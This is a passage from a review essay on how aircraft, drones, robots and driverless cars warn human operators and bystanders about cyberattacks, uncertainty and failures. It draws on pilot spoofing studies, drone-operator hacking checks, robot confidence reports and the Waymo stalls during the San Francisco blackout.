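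The workload results are clearer, and they make the false warning look worse. It raised workload from 24 to 37 (p = .003). A true warning lowered workload from 49 to 42, but this was only just significant in a one-sided test, which assumes beforehand that a warning can't increase workload. The evidence that a false warning increases workload is therefore stronger than the evidence that a true one reduces it.

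Trust in the aircraft's systems averaged 5.5 on a seven-point scale when there was neither attack nor warning, and 4.0 after an attack without a warning. No comparison involving a warning was statistically significant. The one false alarm the pilots heard didn't measurably reduce trust, but Gontar and colleagues expect that repeated false alarms would.

The researchers tracked where pilots looked in the 25 seconds after the attack began, or during the same part of the flight if there was no attack. Without an attack or a warning, pilots spent 60% of that time on the basic flying instruments, such as speed, altitude and attitude. This fell to 35% in an attack without a warning and to 39% after a false alarm. A false warning thus drew about as much attention away from flying the aircraft as a real attack did. (Durieux and colleagues compare their own spoofed pilots with the 60% figure, as if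 it also came from an attack, but it comes from the undisturbed flights.)

The paper's gaze data contradict its claim that attacks and warnings left pilots no attention for the displays of engine and system status. After a false alarm, flying and navigation instruments together accounted for 62% of the gaze, so by the paper's definition the other 38% must have gone to the status displays. Pilots may well have searched those displays for signs of trouble, which would be a sensible response to a warning that their systems might be compromised.

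Random assignment also produced two very different groups. The pilots who experienced the attack had an average of 6,063 flying hours, against 951 for the others. This makes comparisons between the two groups uncertain. Gontar and colleagues point out that airline pilots usually fly with automation and that some seem to find it hard to follow the needles by hand, so the extra experience may have helped less than expected. The estimate of the warning's effect is less affected by the difference between groups, because each pilot flew both with and without the warning. But a pilot who had already seen the needle swing too early in one approach would have been less surprised by it in the next.

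### Why a vague warning can still help

Gontar and colleagues explain the results with cue clarity, or how plainly a sign points to its cause. Orasanu and colleagues developed the concept in 1993 to study pilots' decisions. A low hydraulic pressure alert is a clear cue, while a message to expect weather changes along the route is ambiguous. Decisions also depend on whether pilots have one prescribed response, several or none. The hardest situations combine an ambiguous cue with no prescribed response, as a cyberattack did for these pilots.

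The swinging needle could mean that the aircraft had passed the beacon or that the needle was wrong. Training and experience suggest that the aircraft has passed the beacon, and without a warning, six of the ten pilots turned early. The controller's message mentioned neither the needle nor the beacon, but it still suggested that the needle was wrong.

Gontar and colleagues also draw on Grazioli's 2004 model of how people detect deception. In this model, people notice something that conflicts with their expectations, think of possible explanations, test each one and then decide whether someone is deceiving them. A vague warning can help with the second step, thinking of explanations, because people can't test one that hasn't occurred to them.

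After that, the pilots could use what they already knew to check the distance to the beacon, tune in to other beacons or descend below the clouds and look at the ground. None of this requires a procedure for cyberattacks. Most drivers have not practiced checking one instrument against another, which may be why instructions seemed to matter more for them.

When there was no attack, the same message had the opposite effect. It gave the pilots reason to doubt a needle that was behaving normally. They had to look for a problem that didn't exist, and three of 11 turned at the wrong place.

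This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it, since every warning used the same words. Pilots told the researchers they would also have liked to hear which components were affected and what the consequences might be. Gontar and colleagues recommend an alarm that names the affected system, states how certain the threat is and ideally suggests a few responses with brief reasons. Such an alarm would make the cue clearer and add response options, but a system that detects only that two sources disagree can't provide all of this information.

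Airline crews now have some of the guidance that was missing in 2018. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises them to follow the manufacturer's and operator's procedures first. It also lists steps such as disconnecting the satellite input from the flight management system (the navigation computer) and setting the aircraft's clock to run independently. It notes that jamming commonly comes before spoofing and can trigger a GPS failure message. A crew that knows this can treat the message as an early warning of spoofing, though the interval between the two varies.

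Many aircraft also compare position sources and alert the crew when they disagree, the same principle as the residual test, according to the NBAA, the US business aviation association. In February 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration advised crews to watch for discrepancies, report them to air traffic control and be ready to fly without satellite navigation. The pilots' federation IFALPA warns in *Effects of Manipulated GNSS* (2025) that an aircraft's computers may still accept a false position as correct, and that manipulated signals can trigger false terrain alerts.

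### Asking a person to check the drone

A remote operator can check a drone's reported position against the video from its camera. If the map shows the drone over a harbour and the camera shows a motorway junction, the reported position is wrong. This check works even when the satellite signals are all consistent with one another, provided the attacker has not also tampered with the video.

*Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulator study of 36 people, who first had a tutorial and 18 minutes of practice. Each supervised three drones in one 18-minute session and six in another. They steered the drones around hazards and counted road intersections in the camera images at each target. When an attack began, a drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off course. The operator got a notification 10 to 20 seconds later that the drone might be hacked,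 then compared the camera image with the map and decided whether to override the drone and send it home.

Each person received 15 notifications, seven of which were false. Operators judged 78% of the true notifications and 84% of the false ones correctly. With this mix, their checks made the alarm much more reliable: about 85% of the drones they judged to be hacked really were, compared with 53% of all the drones that triggered a notification. But about 23% of the drones they judged to be safe had also been hacked.

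The published summary understates how many participants lost drones. It says that 17% of participants lost one or more because of incorrect decisions, but the full results mention 12 such participants, a third of the 36. The 17% is probably a share of the 72 sessions.

Operators used three kinds of visual clue. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, analysed 641 attempts from this experiment:

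| What operators compared | Share of attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain, such as a change from land to water | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks, such as distinctive buildings | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Roads were the most common clue and led to the fewest errors. But the operators chose what to look at, so the difference in errors may partly reflect where each clue was available. A further analysis, *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019), identified two dominant patterns of checking and found no significant difference in how often they led to the right answer. A designer probably gains more by asking operators to check over a distinctive road junction than by prescribing a search routine.

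The experiment doesn't show whether operators would detect an attack without a notification, because every attack came with one. It also had no group that received notifications but couldn't use the camera. The improvement from 53% to 85% depends on the share of false notifications, which the researchers chose. A turn of 30 to 60 degrees is easy to see, but the slow deviations that get past automatic detectors would be harder to notice, at least at first.

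The checks had little measurable effect on the operators' main task, counting intersections. Operators who spent longer on checks, or made more mistakes in them, counted about as accurately as the others. But those who spent more time counting made fewer correct decisions about hacking (correlation −0.28), so a demanding main task may leave too little attention for security. Supervising six drones instead of three didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of the checks, but total damage from hazards rose from 9.6 points to 31.4, or from about 3.2 to 5.2 per drone.

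Operators who spent more time on checks were right less often (correlation −0.38). Zhu and colleagues take this as a reason to encourage early decisions, but operators may have taken longer because the images were hard to compare. In that case, telling them to hurry could lead to more mistakes.

### Choosing when to ask

Checking a drone every few seconds would overload its operator, and checks over identical suburban streets would reveal little. Elfar and colleagues therefore developed a method that plans the drone's route and the timing of the checks together.

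The planner needs to predict how likely an operator is to give the right answer at each place. The researchers asked people to rate the similarity of the images in 100 aerial pairs. They trained a model to predict these ratings from the terrain, roads and landmarks in the images and from a numerical comparison of the road patterns. If the camera and the map show the same place, a higher predicted similarity makes a correct answer more likely. If they show different places, the chance of a correct answer is one minus the predicted similarity, so a predicted similarity of 0.2 means the operator has an 80% chance of noticing the difference.

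The planner also has to consider where the drone might really be. The map is a grid of 100 squares, and the drone can move to any neighbouring square. If it tries to fly north, a hidden attacker can let it or push it to the northeast or northwest. After several moves, the drone could be in many squares.

Suppose the reported position is over a river bend, and the attacker could have pushed the drone to any of four other squares. An operator would notice the mismatch 95% of the time in the three squares that look quite different, but only 60% of the time in the fourth, which contains a similar river bend. An attacker who knows the map would choose the fourth, so a cautious planner assumes a 60% chance of detection and looks for a better place to ask the operator.

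Elfar and colleagues treat this as a game between the drone and the attacker. For each number of moves k, the planner looks for the route that achieves

max over routes, min over attacks: P(no hazard until the drone reaches a checkpoint and the check succeeds, within k moves).

The drone has no information about the attacker's moves, so its route can't depend on them. The researchers' planner therefore chooses a series of moves for the drone before working out the attacker's responses. When a check succeeds, the drone corrects its position and the planner starts again from there.

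In the example, the guaranteed chance of a correct answer fell as the drone waited longer to check, because the attacker had more places to choose from. Checking after six moves was a good compromise, with a shorter detour than the neighbouring options and nearly the same chance of a correct answer as after seven or eight. But the drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target against the worst possible attack. The safest route was also longer than the shortest one, so better security required more flying time as well as more of the operator's attention.

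The planner can control workload by limiting the number of checks, but it doesn't measure how busy or skilled the operator is, and it assumes that repeating a check doesn't change the chance of success. It is also too slow, in this version, for a drone to replan quickly in flight. The model for looking eight moves ahead had about 2.2 million possible states and took over an hour and a half just to build.

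Elfar and colleagues showed participants an image of the target and two images of places where an attacker might have taken the drone, one on the shortest route and one on the safest. Participants picked the image they were less likely to confuse with the target. One group favoured the image from the safest route, as the planner predicted. The other group showed no clear preference, and its members said they had not had time to look at both images. The planner can apparently find places that are easier to tell apart from the target, but people have not used the schedule in simulated missions, so nobody knows yet whether the schedule's timing leads operators to catch more attacks.

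### When the alert fails to come

Operators who usually receive notifications may assume all is well when none arrive. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) tested this with 32 US Air Force officers who supervised an unmanned ground vehicle in eight simulated missions. A monitoring system called Sentinel alerted them to possible cyberattacks but sometimes missed an attack or raised a false alarm.

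When Sentinel missed an attack, the officers became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Even so, 21.9% of their responses showed over-reliance on the system, and another 17.2% were less desirable for other reasons. After false alerts, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable.

False alerts therefore did much less harm here than the controller's false warning did to the pilots near Munich. One likely reason is that an operator can often let a ground vehicle wait during a check, while a pilot on approach has to keep flying and decide when to turn. The officers also knew their system could detect attacks, whereas the controller's message surprised the pilots, who couldn't ask about it.

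Gay's doctoral research, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, offers another explanation. Alerts alone didn't make operators suspicious, but could lead them to search more widely for information. Operators who found nothing wrong could presumably carry on. An uncertain alert ought to work this way, provided the operator has independent information to search.

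*Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018), from the group behind Sentinel, describes a planned experiment in which malicious software changes a drone's route and falsifies the operator's display to hide it. Sentinel would run on a separate computer, identify the damaged part and suggest responses, such as reloading the original flight plan, switching to manual guidance or landing. For some of these, it would also predict how long recovery would take and how much of the system would work afterwards, each with a margin of error. This is close to the alarm that Gontar and colleagues recommend.

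Such a list of options could still overwhelm someone who has never seen it. Kim and colleagues say that, without dedicated preparation, operators don't respond in time or choose reliably among the solutions. AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that one pilot also worried an attacker might target the monitor itself.

An operator's background may matter too. Stutts (2020), in *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems*, found that people who didn't play video games were worse at controlling several drones than gamers or aviators, who performed about equally well. Operators took significantly longer to deal with cyber events, whatever their background. Gaming experience was also associated with better checks in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where the two people who played every day judged every notification correctly. Two people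 are too few to justify recruiting gamers, but practice at watching several things on a screen could plausibly help.

Stutts called for more research on how to alert operators to cyber events, and the design of such alerts is still an open problem. In 2025, a project described in the University of Michigan's *Vehicle Controls & Behaviors* began developing interfaces for operators of autonomous ground vehicles under physical or cyber attack. The interfaces are meant to show the threat, the vehicle's condition and the available countermeasures so that operators can respond quickly and accurately without being overloaded.

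## How do robots show doubt, ask for help or announce a fall?

Drivers and drone operators get warnings on displays, but a person who works next to a robot arm or meets a delivery robot on the pavement may have only the robot itself to go by. A robot can signal doubt through its voice, face, gestures, lights or movement. Leusmann, Wang and colleagues review these channels in *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*. They cite an experiment by Hough and Schlangen in which a robot's speed depended on its confidence, and people could tell how certain it was. If low confidence makes the robot slower, people also get more time to step in. Leusmann and colleagues warn that signals that imitate people too closely can seem uncanny.

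*Natural Communication about Uncertainties in Situated Interaction*, by Pejsa, Saw and colleagues, describes an assistant designed to show both that it is unsure and what it is unsure about. A frown alone shows only the first. The assistant is an animated head that greets visitors from a screen outside an office. Its software measures doubt as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. If a visitor is equally likely to be either of two people, the entropy is 1 bit. If one of the two has a probability of 90%, it falls to 0.47 bits.

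The software also records where the doubt comes from. For example, it may have recognised a sentence but not identified which of two visitors spoke it. The head then directs its gaze or question to the person best able to resolve the doubt. Pejsa and colleagues illustrate the system with a single conversation, so it isn't clear how well visitors in general understand the expressions.

Adding more feedback doesn't reliably help. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compares sparse and rich feedback, each in a visual and an audio version, for robots that a person and software steer together. In a sorting task, only sparse visual feedback significantly raised average trust, from 4.56 to 5.52. In a shelving task, none of the four versions had a significant effect, though average trust rose from 4.40 to 5.28 with sparse visual feedback. That is almost as much as in the sorting task, so the effect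 may not really differ between the two tasks.

Trust can also rise without a gain in performance. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved puzzles with a small talking robot. One version offered help and encouragement when it detected hesitation or frustration, and the other mostly waited for questions. People trusted the first version more, as long as it understood their speech reasonably well, but they didn't solve the puzzles more accurately. The study was a small pilot without full randomisation.

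### Motion that shows what a robot can't do

Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements that show what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. When a robot arm grips a cup that is too heavy to lift, for example, its hand stays on the cup while its elbow rises, as if the arm were straining. Without this movement, an onlooker may conclude that the robot has crashed or is waiting for permission.

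The software calculates the movement for each task. It keeps the hand at the point of failure, avoids collisions and makes the elbow, shoulder and base imitate what the hand would have done. For each of these parts, it compares the part's movement v with the hand's missing movement w and scores the match as

‖v‖ × ‖w‖ × (cos θ)ᵏ

where θ is the angle between them. Large movements score higher because people notice them more easily, while a higher k penalises movement in the wrong direction. With k = 1, an elbow movement of 20 centimetres that is 60 degrees off scores the same as one of 10 centimetres in exactly the right direction. With k = 3, the value in the user studies, it scores only a quarter as much. A further term keeps the movement smooth.

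Kwon and colleagues first asked two groups of 60 people to rate videos of different versions of the motion. The raters preferred a fast attempt with a slower return, and three attempts to one. The main study then compared this motion with simply repeating the failing action, for example reaching for the cup, withdrawing and reaching again. It had 120 participants and covered five tasks, so 12 people saw each kind of motion in each task.

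With the expressive motion, 95% of participants picked the correct goal from four options, compared with 60% for the repeated failure. The gain was largest when the robot was trying to push something, because a hand resting against a shelf shows little about the goal, while a hand around a cup already makes it fairly clear.

People found the cause harder to identify. They ranked five possible explanations, and the correct one rose from an average rank of 3.0 to 2.0. Another explanation, that the robot wasn't strong enough, was also reasonable, so an average of 2.0 isn't a bad result. People also said they were more willing to help the robot, but they were watching videos of a simulated robot and didn't have to help it.

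The method only works when the robot's hand can't move to its goal. Kwon and colleagues note that it can't express a failure of perception, so it can't give many of the warnings that robots need to give. A robot with a dirty camera, for example, would need to use words, a light or a screen instead.

### Reporting confidence to a supervisor

A supervisor in another room may see little of the robot's movements, so the robot has to send its confidence as data. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) examines how such feedback affects people's trust and their choice between driving a robot themselves and leaving it to the software. Participants had to follow a path, avoid obstacles and do side tasks while the robot's reliability changed. Their pay depended on how well they did.

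Sixteen people had an indicator of the robot's confidence and 12 had no feedback, according to slides by team member Yanco in *Designing Robots for Humans*. The indicator didn't affect trust, but people who had it made better choices about when to use the autonomy. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload. The groups weren't well matched in age, averaging 22 with the indicator and 37 without feedback, and younger people may switch modes more readily even without an indicator.

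According to a summary of the wider project on Grantome, a database of research grants, status feedback can improve trust. This conflicts with the slides unless it refers to another experiment. In the same project, operators trusted the robot more when they had less situation awareness, so high trust can be a sign that people don't know what is going on.

Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. This would spare operators the constant checking that drivers with the heartbeat display complained about. But a blank indicator could mean either that the robot is working or that its software has missed the failure.

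Robots can also state their confidence before they set off. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this online with 155 people. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid that was dark except where the robot had been or could sense obstacles. Craters destroyed the robot, and debris knocked it off course when it was driving itself. Participants could drive it by hand, switch on the automatic control or abort the mission. They lost five bonus points for a failure, three for an abort and a tenth of a point for each manual move, so they lost as many points for 30 manual moves as for an abort.

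Before each mission, the robot's software simulated 100 attempts and compared the gains from good outcomes with the losses from bad ones. Suppose 80 attempts reach the goal for 70 points each, and 20 end in a crater at a loss of 110. The average gain is 56 points per attempt and the average loss 22, a ratio of about 2.5. The published formula converts this to 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1, which the robot would report as "very good confidence", although one attempt in five destroys it. (The formula as printed never gives a value below zero, so the software that produced the "bad" reports must have worked a little differently.)

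Missions with these reports failed significantly less often than missions without them, but trust didn't rise significantly. Conlon and colleagues call the reduction in failures moderate, with an effect size of 0.22, but their test statistic and number of missions give about 0.15, which is small. The test also treated every mission as independent, although each person completed about eight. Failures fell partly because people aborted more missions, which is still useful if the alternative is losing the robot.

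People drove by hand more when the robot reported low confidence and left more to the software when it reported high confidence. Some participants got random reports, and nobody was told which kind they were getting. Conlon and colleagues observed that participants tended to follow the reports regardless of their accuracy. A confidence report can therefore do harm if the software that produces it is poor, and the detectors for robot arms suggest that it often will be.

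*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), an overview of this type of report, describes similar findings from other studies, including one with a physical robot. In a simulated delivery task, the reports raised trust only slightly, which was arguably the right outcome because the delivery was difficult.

A report made before the mission can go out of date when the ground changes. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, therefore had the robot compare its sensor readings with its predictions during the mission. Their surprise index adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the observed one. If a robot predicts four possible positions with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and ends up in the third, the index is 5%. When the index falls below a threshold, the robot reruns its simulations and updates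 its report.

The robot recalculates only when something unexpected happens, which saves computing time. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a real robot, but gave only a small demonstration of how a supervisor might use it.

All of this assumes that the supervisor can do better than the robot. In the online game, debris didn't affect people who drove by hand, so taking over was fairly safe. Taking over isn't always safe in the field. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a study of 16 search-and-rescue missions, an operator describes taking over because the team lacked confidence in the autonomy. They made the robots roll over and damaged the hardware. A low-confidence report from the robots might have prompted the same takeover.

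### When should a robot ask?

A robot can also decide when to stop and ask for help. KnowNo, a method published in 2023, does this for robots whose plans come from a language model. The model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every action whose probability is above a calibrated threshold and asks a person if more than one remains.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold, as it does for several failure detectors, but the scores are now the probabilities that the model gave to the correct action in past tasks. With 99 past tasks and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the 90th highest probability. Suppose it is 0.25. The table shows how a kitchen robot would apply this threshold to two instructions, with invented probabilities:

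| Candidate action | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl into the microwave | 0.48 (keep) | 0.85 (keep) |
| Metal bowl into the microwave | 0.37 (keep) | 0.08 |
| Plastic bowl into the sink | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Metal bowl into the sink | 0.05 | 0.02 |

After the first instruction, two actions remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. After the second, only one remains, so the robot carries it out. Asking would also make sense if no action passed the threshold.

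A robot with a less reliable language model asks more questions. If the model had often given correct actions a low probability, the threshold might be 0.08 instead of 0.25. The robot would then keep the metal bowl as an option even after the second instruction, and ask a question that seems silly to the person who has just answered it.

In at least 90% of tasks, the correct action is among those the robot keeps, provided that new tasks resemble the 99 in the calibration set. If each step of a five-step plan independently had a 10% chance of error, the whole plan would succeed only 59% of the time. An engineer can avoid this compounding of errors by calibrating on whole plans and scoring each plan by its least probable correct step.

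Success also depends on the person's answer. Researchers can test a help rule with a simulated helper, a program that knows the correct action and supplies it at once. Suppose a robot asks for help in 40% of its tasks, and the actions it keeps include the correct one in 90% of tasks, whether or not it asks. With a perfect helper, it succeeds 90% of the time. If a real person picks the correct action only 80% of the time when it is on the list, success drops to about 83%. Drone operators in Zhu and colleagues' experiment were similarly accurate, judging 78% of true hacking notifications correctly.

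The rule also ignores how much a mistake matters. Putting the metal bowl in the microwave could start a fire, while putting the wrong bowl in the sink costs a few seconds. Let p be the probability that the robot's best action is correct, h the probability that the helper's answer is correct, c the cost of asking and C the cost of a mistake. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and asking costs c + (1 − h)C. Asking is therefore worthwhile if

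p < h − c/C.

If a question takes ten seconds and a mistake takes 200 seconds to fix, c/C is 0.05. With a perfect helper, the robot should ask whenever p, the chance that its own choice is right, is below 0.95. With a helper who is right 80% of the time, it should ask only when p is below 0.75. A robot tuned on a simulated helper that is always right will therefore ask real people too often, including when its own choice is more likely to be right than theirs.

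Robots with vision-language-action models are harder to help because they produce movements directly, so a person has no short list of actions to choose from. The robot can stop and signal that it needs help, but the person has to work out why and perhaps guide the arm. Lyu and colleagues mention two recent methods, INSIGHT and UPS, that use uncertainty signals inside these models to trigger requests for help or to steer the robot's actions.

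The accuracy of failure detectors gives a rough idea of how many requests for help to expect. Suppose a robot would fail 20 out of 100 tasks, and a person could rescue every failure that it announced. A detector like FIPER, at the setting that catches 91% of failures and wrongly flags 35% of successes, would make about 46 requests and raise successes from 80 to 98. Only 18 of those requests would be necessary. A detector that matched the performance of Lyu and colleagues' monitor on its object tasks would make about 13 requests and raise successes to 92. The first detector would rescue six more tasks but interrupt people 33 more times, which might be reasonable in an operating theatre but not in a warehouse. Both estimates are optimistic, because some alarms come after the robot has already dropped the object.

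People may also lose patience with a robot that keeps failing. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot used facial expressions and sounds to repair trust after its failures. After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to give it another task, but only 63% were willing after two. For jobs such as counting materials or scanning for hazards, the paper recommends giving workers photos, confidence scores and time-stamped logs instead of relying on apologies. This is sensible because workers can use a photo to check the robot's work. The paper also suggests that a robot that has failed repeatedly could ask for confirmation before continuing.

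### Warning people before a robot falls

A robot arm can hold still while it waits for an answer, but a humanoid robot has to keep balancing, and an emergency stop that cuts its power can make it fall.

Engineers can estimate how close a robot is to falling from its capture point, the place where it would have to put its foot to come to rest. In a simple model, its distance in front of the ankle is

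x + v√(h/g)

where x is how far the robot's centre of mass is in front of the ankle, v is its forward speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the capture point is under the foot, the robot can stop by pushing with its ankles. If it is beyond the toes, the robot has to take a step or it will fall.

For a centre of mass 0.9 metres high, √(h/g) is about 0.3 seconds. Suppose the toes are 15 centimetres in front of the ankle. If the robot is standing, leaning forward by 2 centimetres and swaying at 0.1 metres a second, its capture point is 5 centimetres in front of the ankle, under the foot. If it is walking at 0.8 metres a second with the same lean, its capture point is at 26 centimetres, beyond the toes. The next step would normally catch it, but pressing the emergency stop at that moment prevents the step. Even the standing robot may collapse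 without power if its joints don't lock.

A bystander has very little time to get out of the way of a falling robot. A rigid robot 1.7 metres tall that topples from a 5-degree lean hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds, its head moving at roughly 25 km/h. This estimate treats the robot as a uniform rod, and a robot with limp joints would crumple differently. Someone who takes a second to notice the warning and react has about a fifth of a second left to move.

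A useful warning has to come before the fall begins. A sound could tell people to stand back, including those facing the other way, and a light on the floor could mark the area where the robot might land. The warning can leave out the fault, but it has to show which side is dangerous, because a person who steps back from a robot falling towards them may still be within its reach.

The capture point could supply both the timing and the direction. The software would have to compare it with where the robot can next put its foot, and warn people when the margin between the two became small. An alarm that sounded whenever the capture point moved beyond the toes would go off at every step.

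It would often be safer for the robot to finish its step and crouch before cutting the power. This takes longer and depends on the balance software, which may be what has failed. If an attacker is controlling the robot, cutting the power at once may be better despite the fall. To choose, the person holding the stop button would need to know whether the robot can still lower itself and whether anyone is standing next to it.

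None of the user studies above tested a warning of a fall. Rescue robot operators described handovers that made robots roll over, but they did so in interviews, not in an experiment on warnings. An experiment could use a padded robot or virtual reality to measure whether people move out of the landing area in time.

### Manners and stress under attack

Ilia Shumailov, a computer scientist, was walking near the Berkeley campus when a food-delivery robot accelerated and started bumping into him. He tried to avoid it, but it kept going until he stepped off the pavement. The face on its screen smiled the whole time. He and Ross Anderson tell this story in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper on how machines and people could signal their intentions to each other.

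Anderson and Shumailov argue that robots in public places need something like manners. Dogs growl before they bite, and drivers use eye contact and small changes of speed to negotiate who goes first. These signals work between strangers, whereas most computer security starts by establishing who someone is. A robot taxi can't do that with every pedestrian. Anderson and Shumailov suggest that delivery robots should apologise when they bump into people, and that people could have a standard hand sign to make a drone back off.

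Making a neural network resistant to every manipulated image takes substantial resources and reduces its performance, but detecting the manipulation is often easier. One detection method, the Taboo Trap, trains the network to avoid certain patterns of internal activity. If these patterns appear later, the input is probably unlike anything in the training data. Different copies of the network can have different patterns to avoid, so an attacker who has learned to fool one copy may be detected when attacking another.

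Once the alarm sounds, the machine switches to a more cautious mode. A car might warn its occupants and come safely to a stop. Anderson and Shumailov compare this with stress in animals, which prepares the body for danger but is harmful if it lasts too long. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by filling a street with manipulated images to keep every passing robot in its cautious mode. Anderson and Shumailov call this attack stress jamming.

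A visible sign of stress would combine the two ideas by showing people when a robot's software had detected a possible attack. This is appealing because people can recognise a frightened dog without knowing what frightened it. Similarly, a robot could warn people that its behaviour had become less predictable and that they should keep their distance, without having to distinguish an attack from a fault.

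Anderson and Shumailov don't specify what the sign should look like or report testing one with people. Results from other robot signals are only partly encouraging. People could tell what a robot was trying to do from its straining elbow, but that movement resembled the action it stood for, and no movement obviously represents a manipulated image. Designers would probably have to invent a signal and teach people what it means. They would also have to consider that the attacker can see it. If a robot visibly reacts to a manipulated poster, the person who put it up learns that the robot detected it, which helps them design one that it won't detect.

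## How does a driverless vehicle warn remote staff, road users and other vehicles?

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark junctions and waited. With no driver on board, such a taxi can only ask remote staff for help, warn people in the street with lights or sound, and perhaps send data to other vehicles.

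### What remote staff see and do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of driverless vehicles about their remote staff. The replies mostly describe remote assistance, not remote driving. The software sends staff a request for help when a situation is ambiguous, and it can reject their advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, gives an unusual road closure as an example of such a situation. At Zoox, a robotaxi company, staff receive images and sound from the vehicle and can see its planned next move.

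According to Waymo's letter, its agents don't watch over particular cars. Each request goes to a free agent with the right training, who answers it and returns to the pool. This uses staff efficiently, but an agent usually gets involved only if the car detects that it needs help. Someone else has to notice any failure that the car doesn't report.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way transmission delay |
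|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Advise, or move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph (so far only in training) | Median of 150 milliseconds from the US and 250 from abroad |
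| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the replies, treats the variation in these delays as a serious risk. It would be one if staff were steering, but the car's own software keeps driving during the delay, and a car at 25 mph travels less than 3 metres in 250 milliseconds. The wait for a free staff member can be far longer. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", but doesn't give a worst case.

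None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help, so outsiders can't calculate how busy the staff are. Waymo also calls its ratio of staff to vehicles confidential, although its letter gives figures of about 70 agents on duty and more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles.

Remote staff can also answer quickly but incorrectly. The senator's office cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The companies had all assured the senator that their software would reject dangerous advice. Waymo's software didn't reject it in this case, perhaps because the car had requested help with something its software couldn't assess.

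### Waiting at dark junctions

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request an agent's confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days after the power cut, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. It also says that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to congestion. The post doesn't give the number of crossings that needed an agent.

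Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in the state. Signals began to fail at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above usual and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

A simplified calculation shows how such a backlog can trap a fleet. Suppose there are 800 cars in the dark area, each needing a confirmation after every four minutes of driving, and 40 agents who take 20 seconds per answer. These figures are invented. The agents can answer 120 requests a minute, but the cars would send 200 if they never had to wait. With N cars, T minutes of driving between requests and μ answers a minute, each car makes one request every T + W minutes, where W is the average wait. Requests and answers balance when N/(T + W) = μ, so

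W = N/μ − T.

Here the wait is 800/120 − 4, or about 2.7 minutes, and 40% of the cars are standing still at any moment. If confusing scenes raise the time per answer from 20 to 30 seconds, the agents can answer only 80 requests a minute. The wait then more than doubles to six minutes, with 60% of the cars standing still.

Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both described these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo vehicles were in the area, and some stopped more than once. The total also includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, so not every stop involved a dark signal.

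In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Somebody had to retrieve the other 60 or so, which is consistent with the 62 that Waymo gave KQED and the "at least 63" in the transportation authority's summary. The regulator had also asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing includes no durations. In March, Waymo's representatives declined to tell city supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

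Accounts of the harm to emergency services differ more. At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative described a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The filing mentions only two cars that emergency crews had to move. City officials reported that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. The accounts are compatible, but the company's filing alone makes the harm look much less serious.

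Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That is fair, but the software did send the requests and wait for the answers. Waymo introduced the confirmation rule out of caution when its fleet was small. A rule that delays one car by a few seconds can immobilise hundreds if they all request confirmation for the same reason at once.

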